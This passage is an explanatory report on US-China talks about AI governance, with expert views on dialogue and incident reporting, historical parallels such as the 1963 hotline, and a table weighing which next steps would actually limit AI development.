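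Sceptics can underestimate what is possible. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on AI governance. Within days, the two governments agreed to hold talks. He may have described Washington's policy community accurately, but a president can agree to talks without its support. A binding limit would need far more support at home.

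McGuire himself accepts that dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA the most realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees those risks and what each can do about them within its own system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect major breakthroughs in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Through regular exchanges, officials could get to know one another and build a record of whether warnings prove true. In the power station example, the other side would take a government's warning more seriously if its earlier ones had proved true.

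The historical evidence for this argument is limited. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an emergency hotline in June 1963, only weeks before the partial test ban, so the hotline had little time to build trust before the ban. China has also refused to use a channel when tensions were high, as in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Whether the two governments use the AI channel during the first serious incident will therefore be better evidence of its value than the number of meetings they hold before then.

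### What would count as a real constraint

A real constraint, like a deep treaty, makes a state or its developers act differently than they had planned, in a way the other side can see. Several possible next steps would not do this.

| Possible step | What it would change |
|---|---|
| A joint text repeating the principle of human control | It would settle the wording, but require little unless it named the decisions covered |
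| A published threshold and deadline for reporting incidents | Each government would have to disclose things it might prefer to hide, but development could continue |
| A prompt report of an incident that embarrasses the sender's own developer | It would show that a government used the channel when doing so was costly |
| Holding back a model that fails an agreed test, with the result open to the other side | It would delay something a developer had planned to release |

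Only the last of these would clearly limit development. A comparable military step would be if either country withdrew or redesigned a weapon because it did not give a person enough control. China may find this harder than general support for human control suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

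The G20 summit in Miami is scheduled for 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are likely to take up much of their time. A text published by both governments, with a reporting threshold and a responsible office in each capital, would go further than anything they announced in Shenzhen, though their developers could still build whatever they had planned.
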